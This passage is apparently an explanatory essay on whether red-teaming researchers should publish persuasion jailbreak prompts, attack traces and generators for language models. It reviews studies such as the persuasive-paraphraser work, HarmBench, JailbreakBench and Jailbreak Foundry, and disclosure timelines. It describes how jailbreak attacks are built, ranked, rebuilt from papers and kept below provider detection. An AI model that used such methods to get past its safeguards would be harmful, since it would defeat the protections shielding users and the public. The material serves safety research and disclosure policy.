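# Publishing or withholding persuasion prompts and attack traces from language-model red teaming

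## What a persuasion red-teaming tool produces and what can be published

Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. The name goes back to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice from there to computer security, airport security and, more recently, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse some requests and often add filters. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what the training or filters should prevent.

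Persuasion prompts read like ordinary conversation, unlike jailbreaks that use strings of odd characters or requests in cipher. They use the techniques people use to persuade each other, such as appeals to authority or emotion, to get a model to give an answer it would otherwise refuse or to assert something false. Verma and colleagues count persuasion among the automated jailbreak attacks, and cite the 2024 paper that set out a taxonomy of such techniques. A tool that writes these messages automatically also records every exchange, and its developers have to decide how much of the record to publish.

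### Attacker, target and judge

Most automated tools have three parts: an attacker model that writes the attacks, a target model under test, and a judge, either a model or a person, that scores the replies. Researchers start from a test item, such as a request the target should refuse or a false claim it should reject. The attacker writes a message, the target replies, and the judge marks the reply as a success or failure for the attacker.

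The simplest tools produce a large number of attacks and keep those that the judge rates as successful. Others feed the judge's result back to the attacker. In several systems that *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reviews, the attacker rewrites its first attempt over several rounds and develops its own tactics. Developers can also use the judge's scores to train the attacker to write better attacks from the start, as *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes. An optimised prompt is one that a tool has kept or rewritten because it scored well in repeated trials.

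All later results depend on the judge, and judges make mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates what researchers care about, whether an expert would say that the reply breaks the stated policy, from the judge's verdict, which is often a poor proxy for it. The judge may be a panel of people, a language model, or a short program that searches the reply for certain words. In a test of factual persuasion, the judge has to tell a target that now endorses a false claim from one that merely repeats it back politely.

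### How researchers count a success

The main result reported is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test items on which the judge rates the attack as successful. The same run can give very different rates depending on whether attempts or items are counted.

Take 100 test items and ten attempts at each, so 1,000 attempts in all, and suppose that the judge marks 80 replies as successes. Per attempt, the attack success rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. Per item within ten attempts, an item counts as broken if at least one of its ten attempts worked, and the answer then depends on where the 80 successes fell:

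- If eight items broke on every attempt and the other 92 never did, the rate is 8%.
- If 80 different items broke once each, the rate is 80%.
- If every attempt had the same independent 8% chance, the expected rate is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing a one-try success rate with a best-of-several rate is like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another in a medical trial. They also ran 100 harmful requests from a public test set at different temperatures (the setting that controls how much a model's replies vary between runs). The average one-try rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success chances of individual requests spread out a great deal, which the average alone would not show.

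Repetition also magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as successes, ten independent attempts that all fail will still produce at least one false success about 18% of the time. Nobody outside the project can detect this without reading some of the replies. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a finer measure, running each attack many times against a fresh target and reporting the share of runs that succeed. The paper's rationale is that attackers have limited time, so an attack that works nine times in ten is more useful to them than one that worked once.

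### What a run leaves behind

Red teams have no common rule for what to release. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) looked at six exercises, most of them by companies. The organisers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three. In one of these, Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models with them. Where the exercise dealt with national security, the organisers judged the specifics too sensitive to share.

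The table runs from the material that an attacker can use least directly to the material that an attacker can use most directly.

| Material | What another researcher can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate table: counts or rates by model, category or method | Whether the arithmetic holds and whether the ranking of models agrees with other studies | A hint about which model or topic is weakest |
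| List of technique names, with definitions | Whether the categories are distinct and complete; a rough repeat of the study with new prompts | Ideas, most of them already in textbooks on persuasion |
| Redacted example: a prompt or reply with the operative parts cut out | Whether the attack is of the kind the authors claim | The shape and tone of an attack, with gaps to fill |
| Single working prompt | Whether it works on the stated model, on later versions and on other models | Something to paste in, for as long as it works |
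| Full attack trace: every prompt, reply, score and revision | Each of the judge's verdicts, the number of tries, and the attempts that failed | Working prompts, plus a record of what failed and what changed before an attack succeeded |
| Trained attacker or code | Whether the whole result holds up on new items and new models | New attacks on demand, including after the old ones stop working |

The order is rough. Someone with no technical skill can do more with one working prompt than with a code repository that needs several paid accounts and a day of setup. The list of technique names has probably become riskier to publish, since a capable language model can turn a name and a definition into a finished message. Authors can reduce the risk of any row through gated release, which means giving the material only to applicants whom they or a host approve.

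Evidence from offensive security, a neighbouring field, suggests that researchers disagree about what to publish even when their tools are alike. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 16 papers on language models that carry out hacking tasks. Ten came with full sources, three printed only example prompts, two offered the material on request and one released nothing. The team behind two of the withheld tools argued that the downsides of a public release outweighed the benefits. The team behind one of the open tools argued, in effect, that withholding a tool can make its results impossible to reproduce, even though releasing it doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce them.

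Happe and Cito favour openness, but they distinguish between product flaws and general-purpose tools. They say a researcher who finds a flaw in a particular product should report it privately, while a general-purpose tool can be released to everyone, as most security-testing tools already are. Persuasion material is harder to classify. A trained attacker model is clearly a tool, but a prompt optimised against a named model is a finding about that model that anyone who reads it can also use.

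### Why a trace can reveal more than a prompt

Suppose two papers report the same successful prompt, but one also prints the 20 versions that preceded it, with the target's reply to each and the judge's scores. Readers of that paper can see which appeals the target refused outright, which drew a partial answer, and what the attacker changed just before the target complied. If the developer later blocks the final wording, the prompt stops working, but readers can still use the record to decide what to try next.

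Automated attackers depend on this kind of information. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes tools that use the target's replies to generate new attempts, and that succeed more often and avoid filters better over successive rounds. Failed attempts matter too, because some methods show them to the attacker alongside the successful ones, as *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) notes. A large set of traces with a score for each prompt and reply is also close to the data that developers use to train an attacker, so releasing enough traces may come close to releasing the attacker itself.

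The same features make traces valuable to honest readers. A low attack success rate can mean that the target is robust, or that the attacker's own safety training kept it from writing anything forceful. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* warns against confusing the two when one model is both attacker and target. Readers need to see the failed attempts to tell these explanations apart, so an aggregate table or a single successful prompt is not enough.

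### Marginal uplift

The marginal uplift of a release is what it adds to an attacker's abilities beyond what is already available. Verma and colleagues touch on this idea for model outputs, where the harm in a model's answer is compared with the harm in what a web search would turn up. For attack material, the baseline is the jailbreaks already in circulation. Both comparisons matter because a new prompt adds little if the answer it unlocks is in any library, or if a dozen other prompts already unlock the same answer, however dangerous it is. When the aim is to make a model assert a falsehood, the baseline is higher still, since anyone can write a false sentence unaided. The attacker instead gains volume, or the apparent endorsement of a system that people trust.

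Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, uses a version of this argument to defend publishing details of bugs that a vendor has not yet fixed. A typical report covers one link in the chain of flaws that a real attack needs. Completing the chain takes substantial work, and anyone able to do it could usually have found another way in. Project Zero concludes that publishing a small number of unfixed bugs has a neutral short-term effect on what attackers can do.

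The point about substitutes also applies to persuasion, because many jailbreaks are already public, but the point about further work does not. A working persuasion prompt can be used as is, and Project Zero itself observes that attackers who exploit published bugs prefer the ones that need little extra development.

### How persuasion prompts differ from software bugs

A persuasion prompt is written in plain language, so anyone can understand the whole attack, including people who would never have gone looking for it. A software bug report, by contrast, takes training to understand, and it identifies a specific place in the program that the vendor can rewrite. A persuasion prompt may also work on models other than the one it was written for. Researchers call it a transfer attack when an attacker develops a prompt against one model and then uses it on another. Whether a prompt transfers has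 to be tested in each case, and one that fails on every other model poses a narrower risk than one that succeeds on most of them.

Repair also differs. A developer can filter a particular wording or retrain the model to resist a family of appeals, but there may be no single change that removes the weakness, because a useful assistant must consider what people tell it, including their reasons, credentials and distress. Because replies vary from run to run, fixes are also a matter of degree. A prompt that worked in six out of ten runs before an update and one out of ten afterwards is much less useful to an attacker, though it still sometimes works.

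### Coordinated disclosure and the 90+30 rule

People who find software flaws have long faced the same choice about publication. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the affected vendor first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. Under full disclosure, they go public without telling the vendor first. Happe and Cito date the rise of full disclosure to the early 2000s, when vendors often stalled or threatened to sue researchers. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules, is meant to remove the threat of a lawsuit.

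For more than a decade, Project Zero's researchers had tried letting vendors set the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team adopted deadlines. From 2021 it followed a rule called 90+30, which gave a vendor 90 days from the report to offer users a patch. If the vendor met the deadline, Project Zero published the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users could install it first. In one example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the details that day, unless the vendor was about to release one and qualified for a 14-day grace period. By July 2025 the team had tracked 2,131 issues under the 90-day deadline, and 95 of them, about 4.5%, had become public with no patch available.

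The rule ended on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists. That window falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Project Zero made the change because language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and work backwards from a patch to the flaw almost at once, so the extra 30 days serve little purpose. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's 90-day window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, from January 2027. Both policies concern software flaws, and neither sets a timetable for jailbreaks.

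The 90+30 rule assumed one vendor, a patch and a clear date on which the flaw was gone. The one-vendor assumption holds best when the researchers attacked a single commercial model and the prompt does not work on others. If it does, several developers need the report, perhaps through a coordinator such as CERT/CC. If anyone can download a model's parameters, the developer can release a better version but cannot recall the existing copies. Software has a milder form of this problem. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, describes suppliers who finish fixing a component before the companies that build it into their products have adopted the fix.

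The assumption of a patch is weaker, for the reasons already given, although the developer of a hosted model can change it for every user at once. Users would have nothing to install, so the 30 days for installation would serve little purpose. The assumption of a clear fix date is the weakest. Outsiders often cannot see when a developer has changed a hosted model, and rerunning the prompt shows how often it works, while the rule requires a yes or no. Project Zero had a similar difficulty with ordinary software. Silvanovich writes that it had always been hard to tell whether a bug was fixed, especially in code that vendors do not ship to users, and the new policy no longer depends on the answer.

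A fixed delay after the report is thus easier to apply to a persuasion prompt than 90+30 was, since it requires only a recipient for the report and a publication date. It may not do as much good, though, because the deadline is meant to make vendors repair flaws faster, and if no full repair is possible, it only determines when a working attack becomes public. Even in software, Silvanovich reports, vendors worried that suddenly shortening deadlines would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, and Project Zero phased in the change partly for that reason.

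Under a trial that Willis announced in July 2025, Project Zero names the vendor, the product and the relevant dates within about a week of reporting a bug, but withholds every technical detail until the deadline. He calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Knowing that a product has a flaw gives attackers little help in finding it. A similar alert about a persuasion study may help them much more, because the names of the model and the technique that worked on it could be enough for another language model to write the message.

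## Persuasive Adversarial Prompts, with the taxonomy published and the generator withheld

The taxonomy of persuasion techniques that Verma and colleagues cite comes from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, January 2024). Earlier jailbreak research had mostly overlooked everyday persuasion, and Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether it would work on a model. They started from a well-known case in which a Reddit user got dangerous instructions from a chatbot with an emotional appeal.

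Zeng and colleagues drew up a list of 40 techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, ranging from logical appeal and expert endorsement to threats and false promises. Each entry has a name, a definition and a harmless example in which someone urges a smoker to quit. The January version sorts the techniques into 13 broader strategies, and the peer-reviewed version, published in August 2024, sorts them into 15.

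### Two experiments and a 92% success rate

To run the study at scale, the researchers needed a model that would turn blunt harmful requests into persuasive ones. GPT-4 was unreliable at this because its safety training sometimes led it to replace the request with a harmless one. They therefore fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of the task and called the result the Persuasive Paraphraser. They used it as the attacker and called the messages it wrote persuasive adversarial prompts, or PAPs. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

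The first experiment broadly tested one model, GPT-3.5. The team took 14 categories of forbidden use from OpenAI's policies and had GPT-4 write three harmful requests for each. The paraphraser wrote 20 versions of every request with each technique. That made 33,600 prompts, or 60 for each pairing of a technique with a risk category. GPT-3.5 refused all 42 plain requests, but some persuasive versions succeeded in every category. It was most vulnerable to requests involving fraud and illegal activity, and more resistant to those involving hate, harassment and violence. Logical appeal and appeals to authority worked more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats did poorly.

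For the second experiment, the team fine-tuned a new paraphraser on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the first. They say the attack needs no specialised optimisation, although choosing training examples by their success is a mild form of it. They tested five models on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. In each trial, they tried the 40 techniques in turn, each in a fresh conversation, until one worked. Each request got up to ten trials. Within those trials, the attack succeeded on 92% of the requests with Llama 2 7B, 94% with GPT-3.5 and 92% with GPT-4.

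These rates are per request, with up to 400 messages tried for each. If every message had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 0.6% would be enough to succeed on 92% of the requests.

Zeng and colleagues also suggest that stronger models may be easier to persuade, since GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. But after three trials, the number of requests they had complied with differed by only one (44 against 43 out of 50), so this is weak evidence.

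In three trials, the attack did not get Claude 1 or Claude 2 to comply with any of the requests. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training may explain this. However, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench*, a benchmark that compares 18 attack methods on 33 models, that Anthropic's developer interface applied filters that outside testers could not switch off. Tests through that interface therefore cannot separate the model's own resistance from the effect of the filters.

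### What the team released

The table combines statements from the paper and the project's code page. A copy of that page shows how Zeng and colleagues changed the terms during 2024.

| Material | Release |
|---|---|
| Taxonomy: 40 names, definitions and stop-smoking examples | Public |
| Success rates, including a heat map of techniques against risk categories | Public |
| Sample prompts and replies | Public, with sensitive details cut and no example on harm to children |
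| Defences and their results | Public |
| Code that asks an existing model to write persuasion prompts | Public, with an alternative method added in April 2024 |
| Jailbreak data for the 50 AdvBench requests | On application at first; under a click-through licence from October 2024 |
| Fine-tuning details | For approved researchers only |
| Trained paraphraser and complete attack code | Withheld |

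The team also told Meta and OpenAI about the results before publication, and OpenAI later gave them research credits.

In the sample material, the team mainly redacted the models' replies, removing names, links and chemical terms. Several persuasion prompts appear in full or nearly in full. The team justified including them by saying they "may not be effective anymore" after the warning to the two companies. That could be true of OpenAI's hosted models, but not of the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

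The paper also included some of the restricted fine-tuning details, such as the base model, the number of training examples and the use of default settings. The trained model and most of its training examples remained unavailable.

Publishing the defences carried little risk, and one of them was easy to copy. Adding a standing instruction to resist persuasion cut the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 92% to 38%. It lowered GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, only from 8.97 to 8.85. A second defence used a fine-tuned model to summarise each message as its core request before the target received it. This cut the success rate to 2% but lowered the helpfulness score to 6.65. The team had trained the summariser on 50 successful prompts from its own experiments, so other defenders who wanted to build one had to obtain such prompts or generate their own.

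In October 2024 the team moved the jailbreak data to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, saying the attack was "less effective now after several months". The announcement includes no new success rates to support this. Users have to log in, share their contact details and accept the licence for *Persuasive-Jailbreaker-Data*. These steps are a much lighter check than a review of each applicant. The licence permits commercial use as well as research, but it forbids users to pass the data on and lets the team demand deletion at any time. The team cannot confirm that someone has deleted a copy.

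### Do the team's reasons fit together?

In their ethics statement, Zeng and colleagues say the method could let everyday users jailbreak models without much computing power. But they consider the risk of a widespread attack by ordinary users relatively low, because persuasion is hard for most people and someone without training may struggle to write successful prompts at scale, even with the taxonomy.

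The two statements are compatible if the first is about the taxonomy together with the paraphraser and the second is about the taxonomy alone. The paraphraser would then supply the skill that ordinary users lack, which is a sensible reason to withhold it.

The second statement assumes people will write the messages themselves, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that with access to a model that has no guardrails, simple prompting may work and training a paraphraser may be unnecessary. The barrier was therefore access to a model that would write the messages, more than skill at persuasion. Models with weak safeguards were already free to download. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mazeika and colleagues used as their attacker, had no specific safety training by their account, although it did refuse the most blatant requests.

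The reassurance also covers only misuse "at scale". That matters to a company worried about mass misuse, but a person with one harmful question needs only one message to work. The experiments did not test how well untrained people write such messages, so the claim that they would struggle is a reasonable guess, though the Reddit user succeeded without a taxonomy or a paraphraser.

### An aggregate that tells an attacker where to start

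Each cell of the heat map gives the share of 60 prompts that worked for one technique in one risk category, and the map contains no attack text. Zeng and colleagues sorted the rows and columns by average success and highlighted the five best techniques for each category. An attacker can use this to see which technique to try first for a given kind of request. Logical appeal, for example, did much better on requests for unauthorised legal practice than on political campaigning, while negative emotional appeal did better on campaigning.

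An attacker who tries five techniques instead of 40 sends an eighth as many messages. This saves money and lowers the chance of detection if the provider watches for accounts that send many harmful requests.

Other researchers soon used the heat map in this way. Mazeika and colleagues chose their five techniques from it in February 2024, a month after it appeared. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a safety benchmark whose developers also took the five top-ranked techniques and used them with the released code to write 1,000 prompts. Both teams were trying to improve safety, but the ranking would have saved an attacker the same work.

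The heat map is only a rough guide, because it describes one version of GPT-3.5 and tests each category on just three requests. A cell showing 30% could mean that 18 of the 20 prompts for one request succeeded and none of the prompts for the other two did. The ranking may not apply to other models. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that models differ in which kinds of persuasion work on them, although two of them, Vicuna and Llama 2, had very similar rankings, according to Cyber Science Lab's summary.

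The team could have published only separate averages for each technique and each category. That would still have shown that persuasion worked in every category, and it would have given attackers less help in choosing a technique. But it would also have hidden the finding that the best technique depends on the request, which is the team's evidence that developers cannot solve the problem by blocking a few techniques.

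### How soon others rebuilt the generator

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to include the attack in HarmBench but could not get the paraphraser, so they gave the instructions to a general model, Mixtral, and had it write the prompts without training it specially for the task. This gave an outside team a working substitute a month after the original paper, as one of many methods in a larger comparison.

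The substitute succeeded far less often, working 16.8% of the time on the version of GPT-4 that Zeng and colleagues had tested, 2.7% on Llama 2 7B and 0.9% on Claude 2.1. Plain requests with no persuasion did better, both on GPT-4, at about 21%, and on average across all the models. One likely reason is that a general model may change the request while rewriting it, which is the problem that led Zeng and colleagues to train a paraphraser. Mazeika and colleagues warn that replacing the original attacker with Mixtral can weaken an attack.

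HarmBench gives success rates per message, while Zeng and colleagues give them per request, so these figures don't show that the withheld paraphraser was much stronger than the substitute. On HarmBench's standard requests, which resemble those in AdvBench, 0.7% of the substitute's messages worked on Llama 2 7B. With 400 independent tries per request at that rate, at least one would succeed for about 94% of requests, close to the 92% in the original study.

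The match is partly luck, because chances of success vary between requests and the two teams used different attackers, judges and test items. Still, the published figures don't show how much the withheld paraphraser added. Mazeika and colleagues could have measured this directly if they had been able to run both versions. Withholding the paraphraser therefore hindered research, because a widely used benchmark tested a substitute that may have been much weaker than the original, and readers couldn't tell whether it was.

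Later work came closer to the original paraphraser. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, which appeared in March 2025, 14 months after the original paper, describes an outside group that in effect rebuilt it. The group fine-tuned its own GPT-3.5 attacker, using the published taxonomy and the original paper's template to rewrite 520 harmful requests.

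Defenders also used the released material. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) draws on the taxonomy for six categories of persuasion in its scheme for detecting jailbreaks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes 50 prompts from a fine-tuned persuasive paraphraser in its tests of new models' resistance to attack. A fixed set makes models easier to compare, but a model that refuses all 50 prompts may still comply with newly written ones.

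Evidence on whether the attack still works on newer models is limited. In HarmBench, the substitute's success rate was 11.1% on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 16.8% on the older GPT-4. The lower rate doesn't show that the warning to OpenAI led to a fix, because GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, two months before the paper appeared. The persuasive fingerprint study found in 2025 that persuasion still got past safeguards, but Vicuna and Llama 2, which it tested, both date from 2023. Neither study measured how the leading models of 2026 respond.

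The published rebuilds put an upper limit on how long withholding the generator delayed others. A rough version was published after a month and a fine-tuned one after 14 months, but papers come out well after the work behind them, and someone who rebuilt the generator to misuse it would have no reason to publish. A person with some programming skill could have started as soon as the taxonomy and template were published. Withholding probably did more to stop people who would have used a finished tool but not built one.

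## Open collections of attacks and attacks rebuilt from papers

Zeng and colleagues withheld the tool that wrote their prompts. Other teams have published thousands of attack prompts, some with the models' replies, and argue that researchers need them to study defences.

### Three open collections

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a study led by the data company Scale AI, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced red teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. Up to three people tried each harmful request, with 30 minutes each. A human reviewer and GPT-4o then checked every claimed success. The red teamers succeeded on 52% to 88% of 240 HarmBench requests, depending on the defence. Six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8% to 68% with the three defences that the team could run itself.

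The team published the successful conversations as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a set of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. Each conversation comes with the red teamer's main tactic, the time taken, the temperature setting and a note explaining the choices made. With help from lawyers, the team deleted all the models' replies and many conversations on biological, chemical and computer security, and checked the rest against US export controls. The reported success rates imply 685 successful attacks on the HarmBench requests alone, so the public set seems to leave out at least a fifth of the successful attacks.

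One of the defences was closed, and its developer, Gray Swan AI, gave permission for the test. Li and colleagues told the researchers behind all four defences about the results before releasing the data.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) made open prompts a design principle of their benchmark, *JailbreakBench*. They wrote that many jailbreak results were impossible to reproduce because researchers had withheld their prompts or code, or had tested commercial models that kept changing. Websites where people shared jailbreaks had also gone offline. The benchmark therefore includes a public archive that stores the prompt, the reply, the judge's verdict, the attack's settings and the number of tries for each of 100 harmful requests. Anyone can load an entry with a line or two of code. Before publishing, the team shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies.

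The largest collection comes from Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*. The title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security, and this one covers 272 papers on jailbreaks and defences. The team first posted it in October 2025 and has since expanded it. They released two datasets on Hugging Face and their testing software on GitHub:

- JailbreakDB holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, plus more than a million harmless prompts for comparison.
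- PromptSecurity-Eval holds 166,200 model outputs from tests with harmful requests, each with the judges' verdicts and the settings behind it.
- The software runs 20 attacks, one of them based on persuasion, against a choice of models and defences.

Hong and colleagues say that an attack success rate depends on the whole set-up, including the target, the attacker's settings, the test items and the judge, so readers need to know all of these to compare two results. They also want future releases to include failed attempts and query traces, because failures often show where a method stops working.

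### How the teams justified the risk

Li and colleagues judged the marginal risk low because large sets of hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating. Chao and colleagues similarly argued that most attack code was public, so malicious users could already produce their own prompts. They added that most of the information their prompts drew out was available through a search engine, and that developers could train models on the prompts to make the models more resistant.

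The argument that similar material is already public is reasonable for any one release, but each release makes that argument easier to use again. A team that publishes 500 conversations adds little to what is already public, and the next team can count those 500 as part of the baseline. JailbreakDB shows the cumulative effect. It draws on prompts that other people had released, so each one adds little, but someone looking for an attack no longer has to search 48 places. The dataset also labels which prompts use an evasion technique and which are plain harmful requests.

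The argument that a search engine would turn up the same material works better for replies than for prompts. A model's advice on writing phishing emails may repeat what is already online, but the prompt that produced it may also work with a more dangerous request. JailbreakBench includes a once-popular template that a user can combine with any request. Publishing prompts for 100 fairly ordinary requests can therefore help people with other requests too.

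Training on the prompts is useful, but large developers could do that with a private report. Open release mainly helps everyone else, such as university groups and small companies that nobody would think to notify. Chao and colleagues report that researchers were using parts of the benchmark within two months of its preliminary release, and that Google's Gemini 1.5 team was among the users.

It is harder to show that publication led to repairs. After the release, one attack's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell substantially, to about 5%, and Chao and colleagues attribute the drop to safety patches. The companies had received the prompts in advance, so private notice alone might have had the same effect. The once-popular template failed on every request with the GPT models, and the team suspects that OpenAI had blocked it because so many people used it. But it also failed on every request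 with Llama 2, so a patch prompted by its popularity is not the only possible explanation.

Public prompts also become less useful as tests once developers train on them. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request. Both worked on GPT-3.5, but neither worked on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. The paper suggests that developers may have trained the newer models against such strings. A low score on an old public set may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles new attacks.

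### Why checking a success rate takes the replies

Readers who cannot see the replies have to trust the judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. Yong and colleagues claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the beginning of a reply that appeared to contain bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and found that the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent and gave no usable information about explosives.

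The StrongREJECT team had five people rate 1,361 replies from four models on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), then compared the median ratings with those of automated scorers. The simplest scorer, which counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, scored replies 0.48 too high on average. A scorer that used GPT-4 to rate harmfulness, much as Zeng and colleagues did, was 0.21 too high, and another language-model judge was 0.15 too high. OpenAI's moderation tool was 0.16 too low. The HarmBench classifier and the team's own StrongREJECT scorer were both within about 0.01 of the human ratings on average.

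Souly and colleagues attributed much of the overstatement to the fact that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. They first tested this on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any change in its answers had to come from its abilities. They then used the same methods to rewrite harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the methods best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers. A judge that checks only for refusals will count many of those answers as successes.

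Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests with their stricter scorer and found that most did poorly. They single out persuasive adversarial prompts as one of the few effective attacks. Readers who had only the published success rates could not have told these prompts apart from attacks that produced useless replies.

Later work has confirmed the side effect on newer models. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral 8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55% of plain harmful requests, but to an average of only 25% across 16 attacks that rewrote those requests. In some cases the model could no longer interpret the rewritten request. An attack can therefore have a low success rate because the model didn't understand the requests, and readers can tell this only from the model's replies.

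Scoring also remains unreliable, even with one of the better judges. The HarmBench classifier reads a reply alongside a description of the harmful behaviour, and researchers have to choose that description. Hong and colleagues ran it twice on the same saved replies to one attack. When they supplied the full attack prompt as the description, it marked 83% to 94% of the replies as harmful, depending on which model had written the attacks. When they supplied the original plain request, it marked 3% to 18%. A separate judge that saw only the replies marked 27% to 61% as harmful.

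The attack and the target were the same each time. Hong and colleagues suggest that the attack prompt may bias the classifier towards a verdict of harmful, while the plain request may make it miss replies to a disguised version of the question. They have not yet checked the verdicts against human ratings, so nobody knows which of the three figures is most accurate, and a paper could report any of them without fabricating data.

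For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 attacks and replies, added 100 harmless examples, and compared six automated judges against the labels. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B matched the labels more than 90% of the time. The HarmBench classifier matched them 78% of the time and often flagged harmless examples, although it had shown almost no average bias in the StrongREJECT study. A simple rule-based judge matched them 56% of the time. The team published the labelled set so that others could test new judges on it.

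If the replies are saved, another researcher can score them with a better judge years later without rerunning the attack. For hosted models, this may be the only way to check an old result, because the tested version may have been changed or withdrawn. Hong and colleagues treat results from such models as measurements made on a particular date.

Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks does less well by this standard. Three of the four defences are open, so readers can resend the prompts to them. But each message responds to what the model said before, and if the model answers differently, the remaining messages may no longer make sense. Anyone who wants to confirm the original success rates has to rely on the reviewers and the GPT-4o filter.

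Souly and colleagues reduced the danger of publishing replies by choosing requests to which anyone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so a jailbroken reply would reveal nothing new. Other teams could choose their test items the same way and release complete records of the exchanges, but they would learn less about the most serious harms, where a reply could itself be dangerous.

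### Thirty attacks rebuilt from published papers

Some teams withhold their code but describe the attack in a paper. The protection this gives depends on how easily others can recreate the code from the description. Fang, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Jailbreak Foundry* (posted February 2026, revised July 2026) with a system that turns jailbreak papers into working attacks.

The system uses three language models. Gemini 3 Pro reads the paper and writes a plan, copying any prompt templates word for word. Claude 4.5 Sonnet turns the plan into code, and GPT-5.1 Codex checks the code line by line and sends it back if anything is missing or different. If the original code is public, the models can consult it where the paper is unclear.

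Once the code runs, the system tests the attack under the paper's own conditions as far as possible and compares its success rate with the paper's. If the new version's rate is more than 10 percentage points lower, a longer-running agent, Claude Code, looks for the cause and tries once to fix it. The whole process took 28 minutes on average, without any hand-written code. Fang and colleagues say that engineers typically add new attacks to shared testing frameworks weeks or months after publication.

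They rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with the help of the original code and eight from the paper alone. The rebuilt versions' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this average makes the match look closer than it was because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points.

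The eight attacks rebuilt from text alone are the best evidence of what happens when a team withholds its code. The rebuilt versions succeeded slightly less often than the originals, averaging 85.6% against a published 90.0%. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since people had judged three of the eight originals and GPT-4o judged the rebuilds.

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks whose code was public, once with the code and once without it. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Most of the gain from using the code came from two attacks.

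| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Points gained when the system could read the original code |
|---|---|---|
| ABJ | 82.1% | 5.2 |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 5.3 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 10.1 |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 34.8 |
| GTA | 100.0% | 48.6 |

EquaCode is mainly a prompt template, so its paper contains nearly everything needed to run it. GTA and SATA-MLM depend more on details in the surrounding code, such as retry rules and the exact message format, which papers tend to leave out. The code mostly supplied these details and added few new ideas to the attacks. Fang and colleagues chose mainly recent methods and those with the largest gains in the main test, so the five are not a random sample.

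The rebuilt attacks vary widely in how well they would work against other models. In a shared test on AdvBench requests, they succeeded 79% of the time on average with GPT-3.5 and 30% with GPT-5.1. Six of them never worked on GPT-5.1, while one worked 94% of the time. Half the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but another worked 82% of the time. An attacker with the whole collection can try every attack and use whichever works best.

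Fang and colleagues write that the system supports safety research and authorised red teaming, but may also aid misuse by making known attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale. They call for "responsible deployment and release practices" but don't specify them in that statement. They also published the system's code.

### What withholding code still achieves
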